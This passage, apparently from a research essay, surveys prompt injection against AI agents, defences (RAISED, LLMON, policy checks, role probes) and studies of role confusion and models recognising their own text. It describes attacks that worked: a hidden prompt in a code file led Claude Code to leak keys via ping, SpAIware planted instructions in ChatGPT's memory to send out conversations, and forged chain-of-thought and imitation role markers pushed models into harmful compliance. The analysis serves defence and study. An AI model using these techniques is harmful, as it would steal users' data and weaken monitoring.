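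The supplier's request for an order number is a legitimate instruction in a tool result, because suppliers often need the number to match a payment to an invoice. The same sentence from a fraudster might be an attempt to get a valid order number for the next fake invoice. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a harmless case in which a user asks an agent to summarize an issue on GitLab, a site for managing software projects, and the agent finds that the issue depends on another one and summarizes both. The label "data" does not record either of the two things that they argue separate this case from prompt injection: the provenance of the text that changed what the agent did, and how large the change was.

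Content in a tool result can even come from the user. Mowshowitz quotes an example from OpenAI's new Model Spec in which a user asks for pad thai from any nearby restaurant. The model finds an old order confirmation in which the user told a different restaurant about a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the model to mention the allergy and ask whether to add a note to the order, rather than ignore the allergy or add the note without asking. The user wrote the information, which makes it credible, but wrote it to someone else for another purpose, so it isn't an instruction to the model.

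Past assistant messages are hard to label as instruction or data because users refer to them. If the user answers "yes" to the question about 9902, the authority comes from the user but the account number is in the model's message. OpenAI's example of a business trip to London works the same way. The model proposes a total budget of $4,000, which the user hasn't mentioned, and asks whether to go ahead. Once the user agrees, the model must keep to that figure. Now suppose that someone changes 9902 to 5518 in the stored question after the user has answered. The "yes" would then appear to cover an account that the user never saw. The user's message would have the correct tag and rank, but the agent would still be wrong about what the user had approved.

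### The cost of ignoring instructions in tool results

One could accept some of this confusion for the sake of safety and train the agent never to follow instructions in tool results. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) examines models with defences that push in this direction. In its example, a user tells an agent to change a password without further help, and the procedure requires a verification code. The original model fetches the code with its tools and changes the password. After defensive training, the model stops and asks the user for the code, even though it could fetch the code itself.

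Dhouib and colleagues saw this failure in both existing training methods they examined. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce a given good response, while SecAlign++ trains it to prefer a good response over one that obeys an injection. Both give the model many examples in which following a tool result is wrong and few in which it is necessary. The model seems to learn the shortcut of using tool results for information but not acting on any guidance in them. In the invoice run, this shortcut could stop a payment whenever the payment tool returned a message requiring an order number as a reference.

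Their alternative, RAISED, starts with a frozen copy of the model. The copy invents small tasks, many of which can be completed only by following guidance from a tool, and then solves them. In a separate role, without access to the user's request, it writes injections for some of the tool results. A second copy of the model then trains on the solved runs. At each position i where the frozen copy generated a token, the training stores its probabilities qᵢ for the next token. The loss is

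Σ KL( qᵢ ‖ p(· | hᵢ′) )

where p is the second copy's prediction and hᵢ′ is the text so far, either in its original form or with injections added. The target qᵢ is the same in both cases. The second copy therefore learns to continue as though the injection were absent, while legitimate guidance in the same tool result keeps its effect.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in tool results, this method cut the success rate of attacks on a Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0% and raised the share of tasks the model completed under attack from 64.0% to 80.5%. Without attacks, its completion rate fell by 1 percentage point, compared with 7 points for SecAlign++. The method also changed the model's ordinary behaviour less than supervised fine-tuning on the same data did. On 500 questions unrelated to tools or attacks, its predictions had a KL divergence of 0.0010 from the original model's,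 44 times lower than after fine-tuning.

So a model can do much better than a blanket rule about tool results. The legitimate guidance and the injection have the same producer and the same role tag, so the model must be using the content to tell them apart. During training, the software could identify the exact words of the injection because it had inserted them. Nobody supplies that information when the model is in use. The attacks in these tests were also static, meaning that nobody adapted them to the defended model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data.

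### When authority is enough

A security engineer could reply that none of this requires knowing who produced a token. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats a program. Software outside the model checks every action against a policy before it takes effect and blocks forbidden ones "regardless of their cause". The same check would apply whether the action came from an injection, a mistake by the model or the model's own bad goal.

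This is right for many rules. In one attack that the paper analyses, a prompt hidden in a code file got Claude Code to read secret keys and send them out in the address of a ping command, which normally tests a network connection. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data, but it ran ping without asking. A rule that kept the keys on the machine would have stopped the leak, and enforcing it would not have required knowing why the model issued the command.

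The updated Model Spec has a rule that fits the invoice example even better. According to Clubic, a user may allow the model to pay a supplier's recurring invoices of less than $5,000 without asking, but the model should stop if the bank details change from one month to the next. The check compares two account numbers, and its result doesn't depend on whether the model, a grammar or a prefill wrote the digits.

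A new supplier has no earlier account to compare against. A sensible policy would then accept an account number from the contract and question one that appears only in an email. But the call pay(1240, 9902) looks the same in both cases, so the checker needs to know the content origin of the digits. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends tracking how information flows through a system for this, but acknowledges that tracking is hard when a model mixes all its inputs. It also says that an instruction's provenance is harder to establish in agents than in web browsers.

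Text can also gain undeserved authority when it moves. In an attack known as SpAIware, a malicious web page or document got ChatGPT's macOS app to save instructions in Memories, the feature that stores what the app has learned about a user. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server by putting them in the address of an invisible image. Text in Memories would normally deserve trust as a record of the user's preferences, but a label based on where these instructions were stored could not show that they came from an attacker.

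Blocking an action also doesn't explain how to prevent the next attempt. If the agent tries to pay a fraudster's account, someone should look at the email, but if it tries to pay the invented account 4417, someone should look at the model. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's list of risks used to put being misled by a third party and the model's own misunderstandings together under "misaligned goals", but it now has separate entries for third-party manipulation and for failures that originate with GPT. To classify an incident this way, OpenAI needs to know where the bad content came from, even if the user authorized neither payment.

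### When role tags identify the producer

A company could make role tags reliable if it controlled the model, the harness and the stored history. Its software would write the assistant tag only around tokens that came from the sampler, it would reject prefills, and nobody could edit old messages. The tag would then identify the producer. The argument about 4417 wouldn't apply, because the clerk's version of the run couldn't occur.

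OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec defines a message's role as its source, and an assistant message as one "sampled from the language model", but it also allows developers to send assistant messages that the model never generated. The user role covers input from users and is also "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". So a role tag identifies who produced the text only if the developer uses neither option, and a reader can't tell that from the context.

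The documentation for Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, shows what can happen without the guarantee. Its *Trusted message history* guidance covers conversations that a program loads from a source it doesn't control, such as a web request or a shared store. If the last message in such a history contains a tool call, the framework can execute it directly. Someone could therefore write pay(1240, 5518) under the assistant tag and have the payment go through, even though no model sampled the call. The documentation gives developers code that strips such calls from the end of the history, but warns that forged tool results earlier in the history would still reach the model.

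Even a perfect guarantee that tags are correct covers only whole messages. An assistant tag around pay(1240, 9902) doesn't show that a grammar forced the brackets or that the digits came from an email. The model also may not act according to the tag. In one case, Claude imitated a user's command and then followed it, even though the text was correctly tagged as the assistant's. The guarantee is useful mainly to people and programs that read the record afterwards, and they are relying on the software that controlled what went under the tag.

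### Binding authority to a call

In a more recent proposal, authority no longer depends on roles. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (Shbita, Hind and colleagues, 2026) describes a notation developed at IBM that gives every piece of text a type and an identifier. In the invoice run, the user's request would be an instruction block and the email a data block. A separate execution block would then name the instruction to carry out, the data to use as input and the place for the output. An instruction that no execution block names has no force, even if it looks exactly like the one that is named. Reserved tokens, which ordinary text can't imitate, mark where each block begins and ends.

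Authority here depends on how the software invokes a block. The context can contain two requests from the same user, but only the one named in the execution block is in effect. This is more precise than ranking by role, which would give both requests the same level and then require comparing their order and content.

Shbita and colleagues trained two small models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on 4.4 million examples in this notation. Some examples contained up to three decoy instructions that the execution block didn't name. On a benchmark that hides injections in the results of an agent's tools, attacks succeeded against the larger model 3.1% of the time, compared with 52.8% for a version trained with ordinary role tags. For the smaller model, the rate fell from 99.2% to 5.6%. The smaller model's average score for general ability stayed the same, while the larger one's fell from 74.2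 to 72.8, with the biggest loss in mathematics.

LLMON shows well which text has authority, at least for instructions, but it doesn't show who produced the text. Earlier assistant replies return to the model as data blocks, so a reply that the model sampled would look the same as one that a developer wrote. A developer could put the producer into each block's identifier, but the software would have to record the producer first.

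Tool results are also data blocks, which the model should read but never obey, however they are phrased. The agent can still reply with the order number if it concludes that this serves the user's request, but the notation doesn't help it reach that conclusion. A low rate of successful attacks can't show whether the agent still replies in such cases. Dhouib and colleagues insist on measuring completed tasks as well, because an agent that stops calling tools also resists attacks.

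The notation does not stop the fraudster's account number, because the number is data rather than an instruction, and the execution block names the email as input so that the model will read the number and use it. A model that separated instructions from data perfectly would therefore still pay the fraudster.

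## How models judge where text came from

A harness can put the correct role tag around every stretch of text, but the tag helps only if the model uses it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models mostly rely on other cues. In the models they examined, a passage's style affected which role the model assigned it more than its tag did. They call the resulting error role confusion, in which a model treats text that imitates a trusted role as if it came from that role. In the invoice run, the model could treat a sentence in the email as a request from the user if it was phrased the way the user writes.

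An agent that obeys a command in an email may have mistaken the command for one from the user, or it may have recognized that the command came from the email and obeyed anyway. The agent's behavior doesn't reveal which happened, so Ye and colleagues looked at what happens inside the model.

### Reading a role from a model's activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called an activation. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a fact from that list. For each role r, the probe has a list of weights wᵣ and a constant bᵣ, which it learns from labelled examples. It multiplies the activation h by the weights, entry by entry, adds everything up, and converts the scores for the different roles into probabilities:

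P(r | h) = exp(wᵣ · h + bᵣ) / Σ exp(wₛ · h + bₛ), summed over all roles s

If the reasoning role scores 2 and four other roles score 0, the reasoning role has a probability of e² / (e² + 4), or about 65%. A probe this simple can succeed only if the model already represents the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

Ye and colleagues define a token's CoTness (from "chain of thought") as the probability assigned to the reasoning role. Userness, Toolness, Assistantness and Systemness are the same measure for the other roles.

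The choice of training text matters because, in ordinary conversations, text under a user tag tends to read like a question and text under a reasoning tag reads like analysis. A probe trained on these conversations could learn to recognize questions instead of tags. So Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of ordinary web text and made five copies of each, one inside each kind of role tag. The words were identical in all five copies, so only the tag's effect on the activations could help the probe. They also padded the copies with random filler so that a token's position didn't reveal its role.

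### Style against tags

They then applied the probes to a conversation with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, while the user's messages scored 3% and the model's answers 5%. The probes' training data contained no conversations, so these scores were a good sign that the probes worked.

Next, Ye and colleagues removed all the tags. A probe that had learned only the effect of tags should then have detected nothing, but the reasoning still scored 83%. Finally, they put the entire conversation inside user tags, and the reasoning scored 85% for CoTness and only 2% for Userness. The reasoning tag and a reasoning-like style seem to shift activations in the same direction, with style having the larger effect.

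To test whether this held more widely, they compared users' text in user tags with the same text in tool tags, using 200 conversations and four open-weight models.

| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

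The tag lowered Userness by 3 to 12 percentage points, but the text still looked mostly like a user's. If the tag alone determined Userness, the values in the middle column would be close to zero.

Position was the misleading cue for system messages. Ye and colleagues shuffled the turns of untagged conversations and inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system prompt, correctly tagged, 100 tokens from the start. The prompt scored about 5% for Systemness, while untagged text at the beginning scored close to 100%. This may help explain why models lose track of long system prompts.

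### Forged reasoning

A model has to build on its own reasoning, so text that it mistakes for that reasoning should be unusually persuasive. Ye and colleagues tested this by writing text that imitates a model's chain of thought and concludes that a harmful request is acceptable. They placed this forged reasoning in user messages and web pages, where the tags correctly marked it as coming from outside the model.

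Forged reasoning was tested on six OpenAI models from 2025, using 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. Without it, the models complied at most 4% of the time. With it, the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini complied more than 80% of the time, and the three GPT-5 models complied between 17% and 52% of the time. In a separate test, agents had to summarize a web page containing a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The command alone succeeded 26% of the time against gpt-oss-20b and at most 2% of the time against the other models. With forged reasoning added, the command succeeded 56–70% of the time against every model.

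The forgeries' success depended much more on their style than on the quality of their arguments. Justifications that had nothing to do with safety worked 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. When a language model rewrote the forgeries in ordinary prose, with instructions to keep the content, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

The probes showed a matching change in gpt-oss-20b. The forged reasoning averaged 79% CoTness, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning and 29% for the rewritten forgeries. Ye and colleagues then sorted all 626 attempts, half in the original style and half rewritten, by the CoTness of the forged text, which the probe measured before the model generated any tokens. Attacks succeeded 9% of the time in the lowest group and 90% in the highest.

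### Commands that appear to come from the user

A more ordinary injection imitates the user. Users don't share a single style to remove, so Ye and colleagues kept the command fixed and varied the text around it, writing 212 frames. Some frames attributed the command to a user, some attributed it to a tool, and others gave no source. They measured Userness only on the words of the command.

Merely claiming that the user had written the command raised its Userness. In 1,000 attempts against gpt-oss-20b, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest.

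Ye and colleagues tested whether Userness predicted an attack's success apart from the role its frame claimed, since frames that named the user might have been better attacks for other reasons. They fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the odds of success from several factors at once. With the claimed role held constant, the coefficient for Userness was 6.01, so an increase of 10 percentage points in Userness multiplied the odds of success by e⁰·⁶⁰¹, or about 1.8. Claiming to be the user also had its own effect, multiplying the odds by about 2.3 compared with claiming to be the assistant.

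### Perceiving a source and memorizing attacks

Ye and colleagues use a distinction from earlier work to describe two ways a model can resist an injection. In role perception, the model detects that a command came from a tool result and ignores it, however it is phrased. In attack memorization, the model recognizes a kind of request it was trained to refuse.

Suppose the email in the invoice run contains a command to forward the whole inbox to another address. A model with role perception and a model that has memorized the attack may both refuse. But if the user types the same command, the model with role perception can carry it out, while the other may still refuse. If the attacker finds wording that training didn't cover, only role perception still helps.

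Ye and colleagues conclude that current defences rely on memorization. Their main evidence, apart from the probes, is a set of results from late 2025 in which human attackers who could adapt succeeded nearly every time against models with nearly perfect scores on fixed benchmarks. In their later essay, they cite a test from May 2026 in which automated attacks still succeeded 11% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 25% against GPT-5.4.

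These two explanations omit a third possibility, that the model judges which text serves the user's task. A model trained with RAISED can separate legitimate guidance from an injection in the same tool result. Role perception alone can't explain this, but memorized attack patterns or a judgement about the task might. An agent that perceived roles perfectly would still need to make that judgement.

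### Distrust that spreads to real reasoning

Memorization causes another problem, according to Ye and colleagues. If a model can't use tags to tell forged reasoning from its own, its only defense is to treat anything that reads like reasoning as suspect, including what it has just written. Attackers can then search for forgeries that still get through, and the model uses some of its capacity to check its own work. The chain of thought also becomes a worse guide for people monitoring the model, because the model no longer simply acts on the conclusions it reaches there.

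By mid-2026, the leading closed models mostly resisted forged reasoning. Ye and colleagues' impression is that they do so by detecting that a passage doesn't sound like their own reasoning, which is still a judgement about style. They did not measure whether these models now rely less on their genuine reasoning. One could test this by planting correct and incorrect steps in a model's real reasoning, before and after training it to resist forgeries, and comparing how often it acts on them.

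How far the suspicion spreads should depend on how well a model recognizes its own output. Some suspicion would be useful, since the model that invented an account ending in 4417 should have doubted its own note. But a general suspicion of reasoning would also make it doubt correct sums.

### Why have roles at all?

Role tags now affect how far a model should trust a passage, whether it should expect an attack, what character it should maintain, and how polished its own writing should be. Ye and colleagues argue that the single purpose behind these uses is to isolate competing objectives so that developers can train for each separately.

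When models wrote their reasoning and answer in the same turn, rewarding concise answers also discouraged exploration, though good reasoning may need to go down some dead ends. Giving reasoning its own role let developers reward the two differently.

The same account explains the other divisions between roles. Training usually doesn't ask the model to predict the user's words, so the activations on those words can be used mainly for understanding them. On its own words, the model has to understand the text so far and choose the next token at the same time. The division between user and tool separates commands from information. On this view, role confusion occurs when the objectives mix again.

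The theory also suggests new roles. Ye and colleagues propose one for plans, which coding agents often write and then abandon partway through a task. They point out that agents usually store the plan as tool output, which training teaches models to treat as temporary information.

They don't test this theory of what roles are useful for. But it would explain why Codex can put its note about the working directory under the user tag without causing problems, since on this theory a tag mainly indicates how the model should process a passage.

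### Perception or persuasion?

The drop from 61% to 10% is the most striking result in the paper, but it is hard to interpret because rewording an argument can make it less convincing even if every claim survives. A confident, official tone may sway even a reader who knows that a stranger wrote the text. The success of irrelevant justifications is some evidence against this explanation, since they had little besides tone to persuade with, but tone is what the rewording changed, so the explanation can't be ruled out.

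The probe results also don't establish that CoTness causes compliance, because style affects CoTness and might separately affect compliance, which would make the two rise and fall together. This is especially a problem for the curve from 9% to 90%, which pools forgeries in the original style with rewritten ones. These groups already differed greatly in both CoTness and compliance. The experiment with a fixed command is better evidence, but a claim that the user wrote something can also work by persuasion. A model could identify the words as coming from a web page and still treat the claim as true.

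A more direct test edits the model's activations and leaves the text unchanged. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) did this in *Readable Before Actionable* with Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. They studied whether a command such as "Calculate 24 plus 76" appears as something to carry out or as part of a note to summarize. This is a slightly different distinction, which concerns the text's authority more than who produced it. They found the direction in the activations that separates the two cases. In a controlled set of attacks, pushing activations back along that direction lowered the attack success rate from 46% to 26% and left accuracy on ordinary tasks unchanged. Because the text was the same, its persuasiveness can't explain the drop, so something along that direction does affect whether the model obeys.

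The effect of an edit depends on the layer where it is made. In another test, Yu and colleagues took pairs of requests, one needing a weather tool and the other a calculator, and copied the part of the activation along the role direction from one to the other. At layers 8 to 16, this never changed the model's choice of tool, although probes could read the role at earlier layers than those where edits had much effect. At layers 18 to 22, it changed the choice in 82–98% of cases, while copying the rest of the activation changed it in only 4–7%. But both requests in each pair were genuine, so the direction must carry more than the difference between a command and a note.

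### How much a probe can show

A probe can predict a role accurately without finding what the model uses to make its decisions. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, trained probes to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B would follow the system message or the user when the two conflicted. Three standard methods reached accuracies of 81%, 97% and 92%, but found very different directions. One direction best separated the outcomes on four of the conflicts, but adding it to the activations raised obedience to the system message from 13.2% to only 15.6%. Adding an average of four other probes raised it to 53.0%.

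Probes can also learn to detect the wrong thing. According to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), a standard probe for detecting attacks on Qwen3-8B also flagged 98% of harmless look-alikes in applications it had seen before. Ye and colleagues guarded against this by using the same text for every role. They had less protection against a second problem, that some models do not represent every role in a way a linear probe can read. All the models they tested clearly separated user from assistant, but fewer clearly separated reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b, which they used for most of their detailed results, did this unusually well. The models they probed have between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and only the companies that own the large closed models can probe them in this way.

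*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) is a partial replication on two newer open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. Gupta and Tembey adapted the role probes to measure Systemness in untrusted text, and compared 2,000 attacks on each model with 1,000 harmless prompts. They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The role probes reached 0.82 on Qwen and 0.80 on Gemma for successful attacks, and 0.63 and 0.76 for failed ones. Higher values for successful attacks are expected from role confusion, but a measure of how much the model's attention shifted to the untrusted text did better on those attacks, at 0.95 and 0.89.

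Detectors trained to detect whether an injection is present showed the opposite pattern. PIShield, for example, scored 0.90 on failed attacks against Qwen but only 0.64 on successful ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that models reject blatant injections easily because they are easy to recognize, which fits the idea that models resist attacks they have learned to recognize. The pattern also means that a detector can score well overall and still miss successful attacks.

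### What newer models rely on

The most thorough follow-up, *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026), shows that style is only one of the cues models use. It separates content cues, which include style and meaning, from structural cues, which are the markers around a message. An attacker can imitate these markers in ordinary text, but ordinary text can't produce the special tokens that the harness uses as real markers. A model could therefore identify every role by finding the most recent real marker. A two-layer transformer could learn to do this, but normal training doesn't require it, because style, imitable structure and real markers nearly always agree.

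Attacks that imitated both content and structure worked on every model tested. The tests controlled for how persuasive a request was by comparing how often a model carried it out when it was hidden in a tool result with how often it did so when the same request came from the actual user. The rates were 47.8% (hidden) and 49.8% (user) for GPT-5.4, and 29.7% and 28.6% for Claude Opus 5, so the hidden request had practically the same authority as the user's. Claude Opus 4.8 was more resistant, at 22.0% for hidden requests and 34.8% for the user's. In these tests, the attacker could insert any characters into a tool result, which many real tools would prevent.

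To separate the cues, Edelman and colleagues asked models whether a snippet had come from a tool. Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely wrong when only the content was misleading, but imitation markers around random web text often misled it. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content. Current models each seem to use their own mixture of cues, so the claim that style determines perceived role is too simple for them.

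Training against one kind of attack can make a model vulnerable to another. Edelman and colleagues trained a tiny transformer on artificial conversations, and at first it judged roles by content and ignored imitation markers. After training against misleading content, it resisted such content but began to rely on the imitation markers. Protection also transferred poorly when they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B. Training against imitation markers gave no protection against misleading content, while training against misleading content helped only slightly against imitation markers and not at all against those in Qwen's own format. These results support Ye and colleagues' warning about defending against one attack after another.

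Real tags do affect some models. Balp-Straffon and colleagues gave models two conflicting instructions, either with the first in the system message and the second in the user message, or with both in the user message. Moving the first instruction into the system message raised obedience to it by 45 percentage points in Gemma-4-31B and by 20 in gpt-oss-20b, the model in which position seemed to outweigh the system tag. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same change lowered obedience by 29 points.

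*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) kept the wording of instructions fixed across almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models. When a policy at the start of the system message conflicted with later instructions, the Qwen models usually didn't follow the policy, whereas gpt-oss followed it most of the time when choosing an action. The study also moved the policy into a user message, where a line of plain text named the operator as its source. In tasks that involved calling tools or writing files, every model tested followed this version more often than the one in the real system message, by 6 to 49 percentage points. The models thus gave more weight to a written claim about the source than to the tag that was supposed to establish it.

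Edelman and colleagues used role probes to detect injected text by comparing the probes' output with the true role of each message, which the software already records. If a probe classifies part of a tool result as something other than tool output, the software can raise an alarm. Asking the model who wrote the passage also worked, except when the injected text included instructions on how to answer. The probes still caught those cases. They worked best when Edelman and colleagues trained them on whole conversations made of random tokens, and they clearly outperformed probes trained on single messages, the method Ye and colleagues used. They can't detect an injection that doesn't imitate another role.

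## Whether a model can recognise its own output

A model that can tell a user's words from a tool's may still be unable to tell its own words from a good imitation. Researchers have studied this ability since 2024, when Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng showed models pairs of summaries and asked which one they had written. Several models did better than chance. The study mainly examined whether such models also rate their own summaries more highly. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) then examined what a model uses to recognise its own text when it succeeds.

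Llama 3 8B Instruct recognised its own writing partly by length, because it usually wrote more than people did. When Ackerman and Panickssery trimmed all the texts to the same length, the model could still tell its own from human ones but mostly failed to tell them from other chat models'. They also showed the model one text at a time and asked whether it had written it. The model gave "Yes" a higher probability for its own text than for the matching human one in 52% to 66% of cases, depending on the collection, where guessing would give 50%. The base model, before the training that turns it into an assistant, stayed at about 50%.

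They then found a direction in the chat model's activations linked to claims of authorship. Pushing the activations one way along it made the model claim to have written practically any text, and pushing them the other way made it deny this. Applying the same push only while the model read a text also changed whether it claimed to have written it.

Asking a model who wrote a text tests explicit recognition. Recognition can also be implicit, when a model's predictions change on its own text even though nobody has asked who wrote it.

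### Entropy on a model's own text

The output entropy measures how undecided a model is about the next token. If p(v) is the probability it gives to token v, the entropy is:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

If one token has all the probability, H is 0. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a split of 99% to 1% gives 0.06. Surprise concerns the token w that actually comes next:

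S = −log p(w)

A token with a probability of 0.99 has a surprise of 0.01 nats, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6 nats. When the model samples w from p, the average surprise is exactly H, the entropy of p. Over a long stretch of the model's own text, the average surprise is therefore about equal to the average entropy.

*From Simulation to Enaction*, by Asvin G. and Jack Lindsey, reports that the output entropy of post-trained models is three to four times lower on text they generated than on other text. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on ordinary web pages. But web pages are probably harder to predict than chat replies regardless of who wrote them, so authorship probably doesn't explain all of that difference.

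In a fairer test, five chat models answered the same 20 questions and then read one another's answers. Each model's entropy was lowest on its own answers. Qwen's was lowest on Qwen's answers rather than Llama's, so Llama's low entropy on its own answers wasn't simply because they were easy for any model to predict. Llama's entropy fell further when the text was in an assistant turn, but it was still lowest on Llama's own answers when they were in a user turn or had no role tags. The base version of Llama had almost the same entropy on the chat version's answers as on other models' answers.

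The gap depends on model size. G. and Lindsey found no gap in models with about 2 billion parameters and a gap of 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion. They report the three-to-four-fold figure for models of all sizes, so in the small models it must come from differences other than authorship, such as the assistant tag.

They also traced the effect through OLMo-3 32B, an open model with published checkpoints from each stage of training. The base model had no gap. Supervised fine-tuning produced one, but only in assistant turns. Elsewhere, the model's entropy was higher on its own text than on other models' text. Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, extended the gap to user turns and untagged text. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers then widened it.

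The effect's early appearance is odd because the supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization used off-policy text. G. and Lindsey suggest that training makes the model more confident in assistant turns, which makes its own tokens there less surprising, and that this low surprise lowers entropy further. They don't claim this is the full explanation.

There is some evidence inside the network that models have learned the distinction between x and do(x) that Ortega and colleagues recommended. When the assistant turns in a conversation came from another model, the activations that track entropy and surprise lay in directions almost unrelated to those for the model's own turns, although the chat format was the same. But lower entropy here means only that the model is more certain of its next words, so the finding doesn't establish that models have learned the distinction. An agent that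 is sure it is about to write 4417 in a payment call should ideally still be able to doubt that 4417 is the supplier's account. The experiments didn't measure that doubt.

### How surprise changes the next prediction

Surprise seems to cause part of the entropy effect. G. and Lindsey took a fixed context in which the model's output entropy was H, appended one token with surprise S, and recorded the entropy H′ at the next position. They repeated this with tokens ranging from the model's favorite to much less likely ones. The results roughly fit a straight line:

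(H′ − H) / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β

The fraction on the right is the excess surprise, relative to what the model expected. The slope a was similar for a chat model in a chat, the same model reading web text, and a base model reading web text. The constant β was near zero for web text but strongly negative in a chat. So in a chat, entropy falls even after a token that is exactly as surprising as expected.

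As an invented example, suppose a = 0.1, β = −0.3, the entropy is 0.5 nats and a token has a surprise of 1.5 nats. The relative excess surprise is (1.5 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 2, so the relative change in entropy is 0.1 × 2 − 0.3 = −0.1, a 10% fall to 0.45 nats. On web text, with β at zero, the same token would raise entropy by 20%, to 0.6 nats.

This could explain why entropy stays low on a model's own text. The tokens a model samples are on average no more surprising than it expects, so entropy can keep falling, while another writer's choices tend to raise entropy. G. and Lindsey confirmed by editing activations that surprise has a causal role. Output entropy rose when they moved activations towards the pattern for surprising tokens, but barely changed when they moved them along the directions that track entropy itself.

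Surprise is still a weak test of authorship, because other writers can produce unsurprising text. If another writer chooses token v with probability q(v), the average excess surprise is

Σ (q(v) − p(v)) · (−log p(v))

This is zero for a perfect imitator, whose q equals p, and negative for a writer who always picks the model's most likely token. Suppose the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Its entropy is 0.50 nats, which is also the average surprise of its own samples. A writer who always chose the likelier token would have an average surprise of only 0.22 nats. A test that treats low surprise as a sign of the model's own output would therefore rank this writer's text above the model's own samples.

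### Comparing an answer with an intention

Chat models often settle on a topic before they start writing. In fifty attempts at "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct named fewer different foods than its base model. When a prefill started its answer to the same prompt with "Haggis is", the model's entropy was higher in the text that followed than when the user had asked about haggis.

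G. and Lindsey also tested whether the model could report such a prefill. They told it there was a 50% chance that someone else had written the start of its answer, and asked it to finish the answer and say whether this had happened. To find out what its verdict depended on, they altered the model's cache, where each layer stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every token. The model uses these to retrieve information from earlier tokens when it processes later ones, so overwriting the entries for a sentence changes what the model retrieves from it without changing the visible text.

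In one version of the experiment, the model answered "Think of a food" freely and correctly reported no prefill. When the researchers replaced the cached entries for this request with those from "Describe haggis", the model reported a prefill that had never happened. This worked for all eight topics they tried, though for some only when they made the change at a particular point. In the other version, the researchers started the answer with an opening such as "Haggis is", and the model put the probability of a prefill at 56% to 99% across five topics. When they swapped in the entries from the matching specific request, such as "Describe haggis", the probability fell below 1% for four topics and to 16% for the fifth.

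G. and Lindsey conclude that the model stores its intended topic at the positions of the user's request and compares it with what appears in its own turn. The false alarms may have a simpler explanation, because an answer about pizza doesn't fit a request to describe haggis, whatever topic the model intended. The correct detections are harder to explain this way, because haggis is a good answer to "Think of a food". A model that flags haggis must have some expectation about which food it would have named, but it might compute this when asked instead of storing it beforehand.

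The verdict seems to use a different mechanism from the entropy effect. Swapping the cache entries changed the verdict even after the answer was complete, just before the model began to analyze it. G. and Lindsey also split the swap's effect into a part along the directions for entropy and surprise, and a remainder. Adding only the entropy and surprise part didn't change the verdict, while adding only the remainder reproduced the full change. This fits an earlier finding by Ackerman and Panickssery that their model's verdicts had little correlation with a text's perplexity (the exponential of its average surprise).

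A blogger who writes as kindgracekind objects in general to experiments of this kind. In earlier work at Anthropic, researchers inserted a word into a model's turn along with the internal representation of that word, and the model then disowned the word less often. According to kindgracekind, the inserted representation could have changed only the model's later report, not its initial reaction to the word. The post proposes shifting every token's position instead of intervening in the network, for example by adding spaces at the start. This would preserve the text's style but disrupt any match between the token the model expected at each point and the one that appeared. If the model then detected fewer insertions, it would have been relying on more than style.

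### Which texts a model claims

G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether it had written various one-sentence news summaries. The average probability it gave to being the author was 85% to 88% for its own summaries and close to zero for human ones. But the probability was similarly high for summaries from its base model, and only 5% for those it had written in the voice of a pirate. When told to be a pirate, it gave a 97% probability to having written the summaries it wrote as a dragon, compared with 30% for the pirate summaries when it was told to be a dragon.

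The model's judgement of whether it wrote a text depends heavily on whether the text fits the character it is playing. An agent that drafts an email in its user's voice might later deny writing it, even though it generated every word. The model doesn't claim a text just because the text is easy to predict. It correctly denied writing well-known texts such as the Declaration of Independence, which it found very easy to predict.

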